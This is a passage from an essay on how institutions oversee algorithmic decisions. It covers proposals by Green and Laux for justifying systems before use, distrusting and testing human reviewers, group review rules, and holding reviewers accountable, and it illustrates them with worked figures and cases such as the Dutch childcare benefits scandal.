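The figures are invented, and real courts may treat the two cases more evenly. The pressure could also be reversed if judges came to regard uncritical reliance on software as negligent in itself. Its direction depends on the difference between the two risks, so increasing a doctor's liability equally in both cases would not remove it.

Some offices' procedures create the same gap. The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County requires staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the mechanisms that researchers should evaluate, and it has some justification, because people often override algorithms for bad reasons. But it adds work only when reviewers disagree with the algorithm. If each override takes 15 minutes of paperwork, the alert reviewer, who overrides 90 recommendations in 1,000, spends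 22.5 hours on paperwork, the complacent reviewer spends five, and the rubber stamp spends none. An office could remove this incentive to approve by also asking for a short reason for a random selection of approvals.

The law can also make the human reviewer useful to the organisation. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux notes that the European Commission's draft directive on liability for AI did not seem to apply where a human overseer came between the system's output and the damage. Under such a rule, the reviewer's signature would have weakened an injured person's claim. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

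### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green would hold the institution accountable before it starts using the algorithm. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm, beginning with whether the use is acceptable at all. He would let legislators ban some uses however accurate the software is, and he regards police facial recognition as one of them.

For the remaining uses, the agency has to consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let the algorithm take the main role only if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone until research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

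The agency then has to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with practitioners, then continued monitoring after launch. He would not allow an agency to cite a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green bases this stage on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments there must report on the uses, effects and management of any surveillance technology, and the City Council debates the report at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests using their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations and responding to comments.

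Like the simulator experiments, Green's proposal makes people defend a choice to someone else, but it puts this pressure on the head of the agency instead of the reviewer. An official who has to present the error rate at a public meeting has a reason to find it out beforehand, and Detroit's figure of 96% would have been hard to present.

One weakness of the proposal is that the agency writes its own report and wants a particular answer. A council can also approve a system that mostly harms a minority with few votes, and the Dutch parents suffered under harsh rules that a democratic state had adopted. Laux, who sees much to recommend in Green's approach, adds that it works best where people agree on what counts as a good result. People agree that deaths are bad, but not on what makes a benefits score fair, so a written justification can create an illusion of certainty.

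Green's scheme reduces the number of bad systems that reach reviewers and measures whether reviewers catch errors. It does not make any individual reviewer better at catching them.

### Planning for reviewers who fail

Laux assumes that overseers are fallible, because they may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He borrows the idea from democratic theory that elections, courts and the separation of powers are based on distrust of rulers, and that these checks give citizens better reason to trust a government. He proposes similar checks on the people who oversee AI.

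He distinguishes overseers whose judgment shapes the original decision, such as a doctor or a benefits official, from those who check decisions afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. His six principles are that institutions should justify the system and its oversight, auditors' terms should expire so that they don't grow too close to their clients, groups should make decisions, no oversight body should gain unlimited power, affected people should be able to go to court, and the oversight itself should be open to public view. The last principle covers the results of tests on reviewers and whether a reviewer is really involved. The second matters because research suggests that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, and an organisation can exploit this.

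Laux expects each applicable principle to improve overseers' incentives. He is less sure about the effect on their competence, and thinks that replacing auditors regularly may reduce it. These expectations are based on reasoning, and he calls for tests.

Laux's principle of group decisions comes closest to the shared oversight that Leo XIV discusses in paragraphs 108 and 109 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Laux points out that two people are too few to pool their judgments, and he recommends a third. Whether three reviewers help depends heavily on the rule they follow. The table compares two rules for the reviewers from the first example, who have 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. It assumes that the reviewers judge independently.

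| Who decides | Wrong ones corrected | Good ones overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complacent reviewer | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| Three complacent reviewers, majority rule | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| Three complacent reviewers, any one can overturn | 39 | 15 | 76 |
| One alert reviewer | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Three alert reviewers, majority rule | 65 | 3 | 38 |
| Three alert reviewers, any one can overturn | 94 | 87 | 93 |

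Requiring a majority vote makes alert reviewers much better and complacent ones slightly worse, because reviewers who each notice few errors rarely notice the same one. Letting any single reviewer overturn the system has roughly the opposite effect. Most offices do not know whether their reviewers are alert or complacent, which they would need to know before choosing a rule.

Independence is also hard to achieve. One study in Skitka's report found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. People who share a screen see the same recommendation at the same moment, and each can assume that the other is checking it. Shared oversight may therefore leave each person feeling only slightly responsible, with nobody checking the recommendation.

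Leo XIV connects oversight with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, and should help them do it. Paragraph 42 of the Vatican's note also appeals to subsidiarity, assigning responsibility for managing technology to every level of society. Applied to a benefits office, the principle gives claimants' associations and the town a say in whether to use the software, much as the Cambridge ordinance does. The principle also leaves each file to the official who can talk to the claimant.

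A ministry could also misapply subsidiarity by making the official nearest the claimant responsible while keeping control of the budget and the choice of software. The official would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed for outcomes they had little power to change, and the ministry could cite subsidiarity as its justification. But the principle also includes a duty to help, so a ministry that expects officials to answer for their approvals owes them the time, documents and authority to refuse.

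### What a reviewer should have to answer for

The evidence favours holding reviewers accountable for how they decide, provided they know beforehand that they will be. Naming someone after a harm changes later decisions only if reviewers expect to be named themselves for errors they could have avoided.

An office could put this into practice by drawing 20 approvals at random from each reviewer's thousand and asking what she compared with the recommendation in each, such as which payslip she opened. Her answers would depend on her own conduct, while the number of errors in so small a sample would depend heavily on chance. The complacent reviewer's 980 approvals include 85 wrong ones, so a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 84% of the time. The alert reviewer's sample would contain at least one about 59% of the time, so an office that counted errors in a single sample could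 easily blame the better reviewer.

This kind of accountability only works when reviewers are able to check. Cigna's medical directors had 1.2 seconds and two codes per case, so they could honestly have said only that they compared nothing. The auditor should then question whoever set the pace.

Repairing the harm requires an institution. By June 2021, the Dutch state had paid at least €570 million in compensation for the childcare benefits scandal. No court could have recovered that sum from the civil servants who handled the files, even if their names appeared clearly on the decisions.
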